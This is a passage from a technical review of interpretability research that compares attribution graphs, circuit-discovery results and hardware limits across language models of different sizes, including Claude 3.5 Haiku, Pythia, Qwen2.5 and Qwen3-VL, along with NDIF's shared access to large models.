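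A classifier trained on summary statistics of each graph, such as its count of active features and the total influence of its error terms, reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++. For Python, the model's own confidence in its output scored 0.51, barely better than chance.

Part of this success may come from the labels. A language model judged each line, with instructions to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong too. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, and they also have longer prompts with more active features, so a classifier could gain accuracy just by estimating how far into the program a line is. This would also help explain why He and colleagues found higher scores for longer programs. A classifier trained on Java scored only 0.55 on Python, so at least some of what it learned doesn't carry over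 to another programming language, even within one small model.

### Two models of undisclosed size

Anthropic's own work allows a more direct comparison. *Circuit Tracing* uses both the 18-layer model and Haiku. Its companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, focuses mainly on Haiku. The table describes the largest CLT for each model.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
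|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in predicted MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features, had more of them active at once and still left almost twice as much error. The comparison isn't controlled, because Haiku's CLT was also trained on chat-style data and had a different sparsity penalty. But the direction matches the SAE results for larger models from Gao and colleagues and from Koriagin and colleagues. Within each of Anthropic's models, larger CLTs had lower error and more interpretable features.

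Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size. It calls Haiku lightweight and the other model small, so the findings can show that a result holds in a bigger and more capable model, but not whether it holds both above and below 7 billion parameters.

### Addition in both models

Ameisen and colleagues examined how each model completes "calc: 36+59=". Haiku's graph has parallel paths. Some features track the approximate size of the numbers and lead to features for a sum near 92. Others track the last digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to features for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95.

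Changing the features in Haiku mostly confirmed this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. Suppressing the features for approximate size left the last-digit path mostly intact.

Ameisen and colleagues present Haiku's graph because its patterns are clearer, but they report that the smaller model's graph has the same structure. The smaller model adds much better when the prompt starts with "calc:", which Haiku doesn't need. The shared structure supports the claim, one of the four distinguished earlier, that both models use the same algorithm. It provides little evidence about whether the features sit at the same relative depth or contribute in the same proportions.

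One step in the algorithm may be unavoidable. Suppose a single feature reads the two numbers directly and should be active whenever they sum to 5. Its score is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

If both scores on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of digits, before it can have features for the sum. This is a good reason to expect similar steps in models of any size. But the same constraint applies to the features of a CLT, so some of the similarity could come from using the same tool on both models. Other researchers have found parallel shortcuts for addition by studying individual neurons, which makes it less likely that the CLT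 produced the whole pattern.

Haiku also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year 1995 by adding the volume number to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

The Dallas question allows another comparison, between models from different developers. Both Haiku and Gemma-3-4B-it use Texas as an intermediate step, and swapping in California changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in Haiku that runs alongside the two-step path. The methods differed, so the agreement can't come from a shared tool. The results don't establish how much each model relies on the Texas step.

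### Features shared between languages

The two Anthropic models differ most clearly in how they handle different languages. Lindsey and colleagues first asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. A feature could therefore be active in all three languages but matter much less in one than in another.

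Interventions supported the idea that some parts are shared across languages. Replacing the "antonym" features in each language with "synonym" features from an English prompt made Haiku give a synonym in the right language. This required setting the new features to six times their normal strength, though the answer began to change at about four times in every language.

To compare the models, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then calculated

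overlap = features active in both / features active in either

If 60 features are active in both texts and 40 more are active in only one, the overlap is 60%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low near the input and output, where the model handles particular words.

Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. Lindsey and colleagues don't state a ratio in the text that accompanies their charts. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of online notes about the paper, gives a second-hand figure that puts Haiku's share of common features at more than twice that of smaller models.

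The difference in overlap suggests that conclusions about how a small model handles languages may not apply to a larger one, even if both have some features shared across languages. The difference could come from Haiku's training data as well as its size. The CLTs may differ too, since larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features. But narrower features would probably match less often across languages, so this is unlikely to explain Haiku's higher overlap. Results from only two models can't show how overlap would change at a third size.

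### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. The published examples are successes chosen from that quarter, and each covers only a small part of what the model does. They found features for a planned rhyming word in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have had no feature for the word.

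Frozen attention is one reason for the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. The graph therefore misses the induction mechanism, which researchers had already worked out in two-layer models. In other cases the error terms hide the mechanism. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

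Even a readable graph may describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). The effects diverged further with every layer after that, and larger dictionaries made their size even less accurate. Errors could build up over many more layers in an 80-layer model, but nobody has published this test at that depth.

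Larger dictionaries also add work for the researcher. Features became narrower as the CLT grew. Each feature covered only some contexts, so none was active in all twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". A researcher who uses a larger CLT to reduce error therefore has to group more features by hand, and the choice of groups affects which mechanism the researcher finds.

Public tools allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. Per-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 3 models both below and above 7 billion parameters, so researchers could trace addition in all of them with one method. McDougall and colleagues list part of this as an open problem, asking whether the 4B model adds numbers the way Anthropic found that Haiku does.

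## Which model sizes researchers study, and shared access to larger ones

The memory that lenses, dictionaries and attribution graphs require gives researchers a reason to stay with small models, but it doesn't show how many do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to count them. Alongside NNsight, they run the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets outside researchers experiment on large open models, so they had some incentive to find that few people study such models.

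### A count of 184 papers

They began with the 411 works in the reference list of a 2024 survey of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They removed surveys, tutorials, software reports and papers without experiments on models. They also removed papers that used only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers, and anything from before 2019. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

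In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%. More capable open models existed by then, and a small number of papers used models that scored 70% or more. The median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The 40% threshold is based on ability, which is only loosely tied to size. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 16 models on 800 reasoning questions, and a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters answered 64.8% correctly, while a Qwen model with 14 billion answered 51.0% correctly. Some of the MMLU scores are also estimates, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the scores of similarly sized models when a model, usually an older one, had no published score.

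Counting only the largest model in each paper probably overstates how much research was done on large models, since a paper with nearly all its work on GPT-2 and one check on a 70B model would count as a 70B paper. The size ratio can also mislead, because it can rise even while researchers move to larger models, as long as developers do so faster.

The sample ends in 2024, and there seems to be no newer count by model size. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. The 60.6% therefore describes the field when it was much smaller.

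### Three projects from 2026

Recent papers that describe their hardware give a more current picture, although three of them can't replace a count.

| Project | Models studied internally | Hardware | What the researchers recorded or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 2–3B and 7–9B | One 48 GB GPU | Effect of patching each attention head |
| Long reasoning | 7B to 32B | Three 80 GB H100s for the larger models | Five layers at every tenth token of long answers |
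| Similarity between models | 1.5B to 72B | Two 80 GB A100s for the largest models | One vector per layer for each prompt |

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why models fail at questions such as how many times "i" occurs in "distribution". They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, in both base and chat versions. Probes at the end of the word recovered the right count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, yet the models' answers were close to chance. Components in the last layers suppressed the right answer in both the smaller and larger models. Datta and colleagues chose these sizes because they make experiments "more manageable", and they acknowledge that much larger models could behave differently.

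The GPU that Datta and colleagues used explains part of this limit. A 48 GB card holds at most 12 billion parameters at 4 bytes each, the default in the TransformerLens library they used, or 24 billion at 2 bytes each. Running time explains the other part. They patched each head separately and, in one of their main results, averaged over 1,000 examples. Llama 70B has 5,120 heads, so the same test would take 5.1 million runs even at a single token position, or about 30 days at half a second per run. Processing short prompts in batches would cut this time considerably.

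Time and storage were the main obstacles for Gjølbye and colleagues, who recorded a model's activations while it wrote answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The recordings filled about 3 TB, and generating and recording the answers took several weeks to months. Saving the activations greatly slowed generation and took more time than the generation itself.

The same three H100s could have held a 70B model, since they have 240 GB together and the weights would leave 99 GB free. The recordings would not have grown much either, because a vector from Llama 70B is only 1.6 times as long as one from the 32B models. Gjølbye and colleagues did include models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, but only to estimate how hard each problem was by checking whether those models solved it.

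Recording activations from the finished answers afterwards, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking, would have given the same values apart from rounding and might have saved some of the time. Storage would still have been a constraint, since keeping activations for every token at all 64 layers of a 32B model would have taken 128 times as much space.

Usama and Chang needed far less data because they compared how different models represent a whole question, keeping only the last token's vector from each layer. For Llama 3.1 70B, this is 80 vectors per prompt, or about 1 GB for all 800 prompts at 2 bytes per number. Gjølbye and colleagues stored about 270 GB per model on average, although their largest models were less than half the size of Llama 3.1 70B. Usama and Chang estimated their total computing time at about 30 GPU-hours.

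They made their finer measurements only on smaller models, examining attention patterns in six models of up to 7 billion parameters and switching off individual heads in six models of up to 3.2 billion. They don't explain this choice, and memory is an unlikely reason, because switching off a head takes no extra memory. They tested the heads of three layers on 30 problems. The same test on Llama 70B would take 5,760 runs, or 48 minutes at half a second each, and longer if the answers ran to several tokens.

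The amount of data a researcher keeps and the number of runs a method needs can limit model size as much as the memory needed for the weights. One project studied a model with 72 billion parameters using two 80 GB cards, while another used three such cards for months and stopped at 32 billion.

### Reasons other than memory

Outside researchers cannot access the activations of closed models because the developers keep the parameters private and sell only the output. Gjølbye and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their difficulty estimates, but could collect only the models' answers. The strongest commercial models would therefore be missing from most interpretability papers even if researchers had unlimited memory.

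Splitting a large open model across several machines also takes engineering work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that such barriers help explain the 60.6% figure they report, but their data can't separate this explanation from the others.

Small models also let researchers test more ideas in a day. On one machine, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched a batch of 32 sentences in 0.07 seconds with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and in 0.34 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B. At these speeds, tests that take two hours on GPT-2 XL would take more than nine on Llama 3.1 8B. Most early versions of an experiment fail, so many researchers would reasonably start with the smaller model, and some never get to the larger one.

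Earlier research also affects which models researchers study. Testing a new way of finding circuits requires a circuit that others have already mapped, which is why Wang, Yang and colleagues tested PAHQ on GPT-2. Researchers also have reason to choose models with ready-made dictionaries. He, Zhao and colleagues could look for coding mistakes in Gemma-2-2B without training any transcoders themselves. Trott points out that researchers struggle to explain why they picked particular models, or to define the wider group of models their results should apply to.

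Relying on familiar models could mislead researchers even about other models of similar size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models, some of which use grouped-query attention, a design in which several attention heads share keys and values to save memory. In those models, the circuits depended mostly on one or two heads. In models of comparable size where each head has its own keys and values, as in GPT-2 and Pythia, the circuits were spread across more heads and were harder to disrupt.

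Six models are too few to settle this, and Usama and Chang's results suggest the opposite. In the models they class as grouped-query, switching off a single head changed at most 20% of answers, compared with 43–63% in the others. But if attention design does matter this much, a newer 7B model could be a better guide to a newer 70B model than an older model of any size.

### How NDIF runs an experiment

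NDIF addresses the hardware and engineering problems by keeping large models loaded on a shared cluster. The researcher's computer holds only an outline of the model, with the layers and the shapes of their arrays but no parameters.

An example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues changes a model's answer to "The Louvre is located in the city of". The code takes the vector at the end of "Colosseum" from a similar prompt, writes it over the vector at the end of "Louvre" in an early layer, and saves the output. NNsight records these steps as a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF as a small text file. The server runs both prompts through the model, carries out each operation when the model reaches the relevant layer, and returns only the saved output. With Llama 3.1 8B, the prediction changes from Paris to Rome.

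When a model is too large for one GPU, every GPU that holds part of it receives the whole graph. If an operation needs a vector whose parts are on different GPUs, the server assembles the vector, applies the operation and splits the result again. The researcher can write the same code for a model on one GPU or on twenty.

Several people can use one copy of the model because each person's edits last only for their own run and never change the stored parameters. In the 2024 version, users took turns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to later combine several users' prompts in one batch, applying each user's operations only to that user's part of the batch.

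The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the researcher's code runs | Can users share a loaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved GPUs on a cluster | On the reserved GPUs | No |
| Garçon, Anthropic's internal system | On the remote cluster | No, each user needs a separate copy |
| Petals, a network of volunteers' machines | On the researcher's computer | Yes |
| Ordinary inference servers, such as vLLM in 2024 | Nowhere, since users can't reach the activations | Yes |
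| NDIF | On the cluster, next to the model | Yes |

Garçon lets researchers run any code inside the model's program, which makes sharing unsafe, while NDIF accepts only graphs of known operations. Inference servers are built to answer many users quickly, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted in 2024 that these servers did not expose the model's internals. Goodfire has since modified one such server, SGLang, to record activations at high speed. Its recording system only copies vectors from one layer, whereas NDIF also lets researchers change activations anywhere in the model.

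### Speed and available models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, both on a reserved machine and through NDIF. On the reserved machine, loading time rose almost in proportion to model size. NDIF already had the models loaded, but communication added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

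Most of this gain probably comes from skipping the loading step, since both setups used the same kind of hardware. A researcher who loads a model once and works with it all day would gain much less time, although NDIF would still save them the cost of the GPUs. Waiting for other users on a busy server could also cancel out the gain.

NDIF and Petals took about the same time to run a model in ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster for patching. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer, wait for the edit and receive them back. NDIF makes the edit on the server. It can also compute the final measure there, such as the difference between two answers' scores, so it returns only a few numbers.

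Researchers can use only the models that NDIF has loaded and that the developers allow them to access. An early pilot offered Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take 810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and would fill at least eleven 80 GB cards. Closed models remain unavailable. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to run the same system on their own servers, which they argue is possible without releasing any parameters.

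### Large results and gradients on a shared server

Shared access works best when an experiment returns little data. The network in the comparison with Petals carried about 60 MB per second. At that speed, the residual stream of Llama 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens (1.3 GB) would take 22 seconds to download, and the separate outputs of all its heads and MLPs (87 GB) would take 24 minutes. One layer's activations for a billion tokens (16.4 TB) would take just over three days, and the researcher would still need somewhere to store them. Training a dictionary therefore requires either a faster connection or permission to train it on the cluster.

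The server also needs memory for the experiment's intermediate values. NNsight deletes each one once no later operation uses it, which helps with methods that go through the model layer by layer but not with those that compare distant layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 128 heads per layer and a width of 16,384, so storing the output of every head and MLP separately would take 545 GB for a 1,024-token prompt. That would require seven 80 GB cards beyond those that hold the weights.

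Gradients take as much memory on NDIF as anywhere else, but researchers can choose how much of the result to download. In attribution patching on Llama 70B, the activations from both prompts and the gradients total 22 GB and take about six minutes to download. If the server multiplies and adds them first, researchers download only one score per attention head, 10 KB in total.

NDIF can also train small additions to a model and keep their parameters on the server between runs. But a full-precision SAE with 262,144 features for a 70B model would need more than one 80 GB card throughout training, all for one user on a cluster meant for many people to share.

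## Circuits for simple tasks across the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families

If the circuit for a task stays the same as models grow, researchers can study it in a small model without the hardware a large one requires. Tigges and colleagues tested this in one family of models and found that the algorithm largely stays the same up to 2.8 billion parameters. In a later comparison, *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention heads matters more than size. Both studies used a task whose circuit researchers had first worked out in GPT-2 Small.

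### How GPT-2 Small finds the right name

The task is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 100,000 such sentences. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them, with an average lead of 3.56. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a lead of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

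A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found three main types of attention head that carry out these steps.

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and steer later heads away from both mentions of him.
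- Name-mover heads also act at the last token. They attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along a chosen route to a later component. They also checked that the name movers copy names in general, by calculating what each one would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

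The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some provide a second way to detect the repeated name, through induction. Others lower the score of the right name. Backup name movers do little until a researcher switches off the regular ones, and then they take over much of the copying. Removing a head can therefore cause less damage than its usual contribution suggests.

The results also depend on how a researcher removes a head. Setting its output to zero deletes the information about names, but also the head's average output, which later components may depend on. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, so they instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This keeps information about grammar and removes the clue to the answer.

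### Four tasks in the Pythia models

EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each Pythia model. Tigges and colleagues searched these checkpoints for circuits that perform four tasks, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
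| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

They scored every edge with a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points between the original and altered prompts. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while all other edges carried activations from the altered prompt. For example, if the full model gave "Mary" a lead of 3.0, the circuit alone had to give it a lead of at least 2.4.

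A set of edges doesn't reveal an algorithm, so they also repeated the path-patching analysis for the indirect-object task. At each of the three steps, they calculated

share explained = effect of the known types of head / effect of all heads that could act at that step

The shares were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the final step. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed fairly level for the rest of training. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

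The circuits did not match exactly across models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already occurred, worked against the right name in GPT-2 Small but favored it in Pythia, where they lowered the wrong name's score more. The same type of head can therefore have opposite effects on the same task in two models of almost the same size.

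Individual heads also changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for counting upwards (from "11" to "12", for instance), which was in layer 5, lost that role while a head in layer 11 became stronger at it. The model's performance stayed about the same. A researcher who recorded only the head numbers would have concluded that the mechanism had changed.

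### Larger circuits and two missing models

Circuits had more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of heads and MLPs in each circuit over training. The correlation between this average and model size was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They suggest that larger models use more heads of the same kind instead of more specialised ones.

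These correlations rest on only six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, two unrelated quantities would give a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction about one time in five, and of at least 0.72 about one time in nine. Only the greater-than result is strong by itself, though all four correlations are positive, which adds some support.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of how many heads a model has. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, while Pythia-1B has only 128 larger ones. A circuit may be larger partly because the model has more heads. To predict a circuit's size in a 70B model, researchers would need to know whether it takes up a constant share of the heads, which these correlations don't show.

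Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit search because of the compute required, which was high largely because they searched so many checkpoints. They used eight GPUs for two months at about a quarter of capacity, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. Scoring edges takes a lot of memory per prompt, but one search in the fully trained 6.9B model would have taken a small fraction of those GPU-hours. The results support the claim that the algorithm recurs in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and any claim about larger models is an extrapolation.

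There is some reason to be careful about extrapolating from the smaller models to the larger ones. Tigges and colleagues found that models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task fastest, while the two largest, 6.9B and 12B, learned more like the 160M model. The trend from the smaller models therefore failed to predict even the larger models' behaviour, though their circuits may still be the same. The quantization experiment by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues included Pythia-12B and found heads there that retrieve the right name, so at least the last step of the circuit is probably present at that size. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do at all, may allow more than one algorithm.

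### Removing heads from Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. A head compares queries with keys to calculate how much weight to give each token, then uses those weights to combine the tokens' values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, with six or seven heads sharing each set of keys and values.

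The three tasks were indirect object identification, induction on random repeated sequences, and recall of simple facts such as the capital of France. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads, removed them in that order, and counted how many removals it took to cut the model's performance by 80%. A low count means the behaviour depends on few heads.

| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts that each model knows | Facts that the whole family knows |
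|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts circuit concentration better than parameter count does. If so, this is good news for work on large models, since most recent ones share keys and values in a similar way. The counts differ sharply between the families, but several problems make attention design a doubtful explanation.

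One removal disables more heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Venkatesh notes that removing one set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables the whole group of heads that share it. A count of 1 in Qwen2.5 therefore represents six or seven heads, more than the two to five that had to be removed in Pythia on the indirect-object task.

The same problem arises with induction. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with four sets of keys and values each, or 112 sets in total. The table below compares the number of removals with the number of units that could be removed, assuming each removal in Qwen2.5 was of a different set.

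| Model | Units that can be removed | Removals for 80% damage | Share of units | Heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 22 | 5.7% | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 28 | 2.7% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 2 | 4.2% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 6 | 10.7% | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 6 | 5.4% | 42 |

By this count, induction is no more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. If some removals targeted the same set twice, the last two columns would be lower for Qwen2.5. The table also weakens the claim that induction spreads out as Pythia grows, because the number of heads rises from 22 to 28 but their share of the model falls by half.

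### Damage in the first layer

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, removing parts of layer 0, the first layer, did the most damage to performance on names and facts. Every later layer builds on layer 0's output, so removing part of that layer could disrupt the processing of any text.

The results for individual heads support this concern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five highest-ranked heads for the indirect-object task were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one set of keys and values. Removing the same five heads cut accuracy on factual recall to 1.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for both tasks were also in layer 0 and shared one set of keys and values. The tasks, finding a repeated name and recalling facts such as the capital of France, have little in common beyond the need to read the prompt. Venkatesh removed heads by setting their values to zero, the kind of removal that gave Wang and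 colleagues noisy results.

In Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer caused no damage. This shows that the model can work without some heads, but not that the layer-0 group is specific to the task. A better check would be to remove the group and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. If those predictions also became far worse, we could learn very little from the count of 1 about circuits for names or facts.

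### Conflicting numbers and different training

For factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, *Architecture, Not Scale* gives eight removals in its text but one in its table. This matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which one removal is enough. If the table is right, the count doesn't change, and only the location moves, from layer 4 to layer 0. The paper also gives 97.2% as the damage from removing all the heads of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but elsewhere gives the same figure for removing one set of keys and values.

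The removal counts for Pythia depend heavily on the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals on the 357 facts it knew and 93 on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew. Circuits seem to shrink as models grow with the first set, but with the 84 shared facts the count falls from 135 to 50 and then rises to 93.

Pythia-160M did far worse than random guessing on the repeated random sequences, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no working induction circuit. But one of its heads had the attention pattern of an induction head, and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the model's indirect-object circuit. The random sequences may have been a poor test for such a small model because they are so unlike ordinary text.

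The Pythia models also gave the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one in Venkatesh's version of the indirect-object task. The average difference was 0.29 to 0.55, which makes the right name only 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. A modest disturbance is enough to remove 80% of such a small difference.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found much smaller circuits for induction, with 11 heads in Pythia-410M and 3 in Pythia-1B. These counts don't contradict Venkatesh's 22 for Pythia-1.4B, because the methods and model sizes differ. But they show that a concentrated circuit can also form in models with standard attention, where every head has its own keys and values.

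Even if the counts were perfect, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training method. The factual recall prompts also differed, with unfinished sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen2.5. A clean test would need two models that differ only in whether attention heads share keys and values.

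Training alone may matter a great deal. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters preferred the right name in 57% of sentences, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. The code for that paper and the results in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* suggest that the model was a retrained copy, not OpenAI's original. If so, two models of the same size and design differed more on this task than any two sizes of Pythia above 70M did in the work of Tigges and colleagues.

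### Five ways in which two circuits can match

The two studies can reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Trott proposes five axes on which a mechanism could carry over from one model to another.

- Function: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: they sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
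- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- Configuration: their parameters or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

In Trott's view, two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case and lets researchers predict more.

Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the preceding token. The experiment covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times from different random starting values, and took 16 checkpoints from each run. All of it ran on a laptop. For each head, Trott averaged the attention from every token to the one before it:

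R = 1/(n − 1) · Σ over i from 2 to n of A(i, i − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. A head that always put 80% of its attention on the preceding token would score 0.8.

The strongest such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run. A single curve fitted to all the model sizes accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their best heads scored higher. The layer where the heads appeared was less predictable. In the 14M model, it was layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and the heads' relative depth was only loosely consistent across model sizes.

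A researcher therefore can't expect a head to be in the same place even after retraining the same model on the same data. The agreement in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the curves start low, rise once and level off, so any two with a similar starting point will match closely. The experiment also measured only what the heads attend to, not whether the model depends on them, and its largest model had 410 million parameters.

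Applied to the two circuit studies, the axes show how little they overlap.

| Axis | Tigges and colleagues | *Architecture, Not Scale* |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Mostly the same types of head from 160M to 2.8B | Induction-type attention in every model, no test of what other heads do |
| Position | Roles moved between layers during training | Varies within both families |
| Development | Name movers appeared after 2–8 billion tokens at every size | No test |
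| Relation | The same three-step chain at every size | No test |
| Configuration | No test | No test |

Venkatesh reports that as Pythia grows, the most important head for the indirect-object task moves from layer 8 of 12 to layer 12 of 24 to layer 16 of 32. Its relative depth falls from two-thirds to one-half and then stays the same. In Qwen2.5, the most important head is in the last layer at 0.5 billion parameters and the first layer at 1.5 billion.

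Venkatesh's main result, the number of removals, is a measured quantity that isn't on any of Trott's axes. Even if all the counts were right, they would be compatible with the result of Tigges and colleagues, because the same algorithm could recur across model sizes while attention design determined how many heads carry it out.

### Comparisons that cross 7 billion parameters

Neither study looked for circuits in a model above roughly 7 billion parameters. Other work has examined how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but recent studies comparing several model sizes above and below 7 billion mostly concern vision-language models, which take in images as well as text.

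Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL models a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They found a chain of three types of attention head. Binding heads match the word "star" to the panel with the star, relay heads carry that panel's location to the point where the answer begins, and gaze heads read that panel's letter.

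Most of the causal tests used the 8B model. Gandikota and colleagues copied activations from a run with one image and question into a run with another. If the copied activations held the answer itself, the model would give the letter from the first image. If they held only a location, it would give the letter at that location in the second image. The researchers chose pairs for which these two letters differed. Copying the output of 16 binding heads, out of the model's 1,152, made the model give the letter at the copied location in the second image in 85.9% of cases. Copying the output of random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%.

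Gandikota and colleagues then searched for the heads separately at each size and found all three types in every model from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They split the largest model across two 80 GB GPUs. This is better evidence than the Pythia results that a multi-step mechanism can recur above 7 billion parameters within one family. In Trott's terms, the evidence concerns function and relation. However, it comes from one artificial task, and fewer algorithms may be able to solve a task that needs an image than a task in text.

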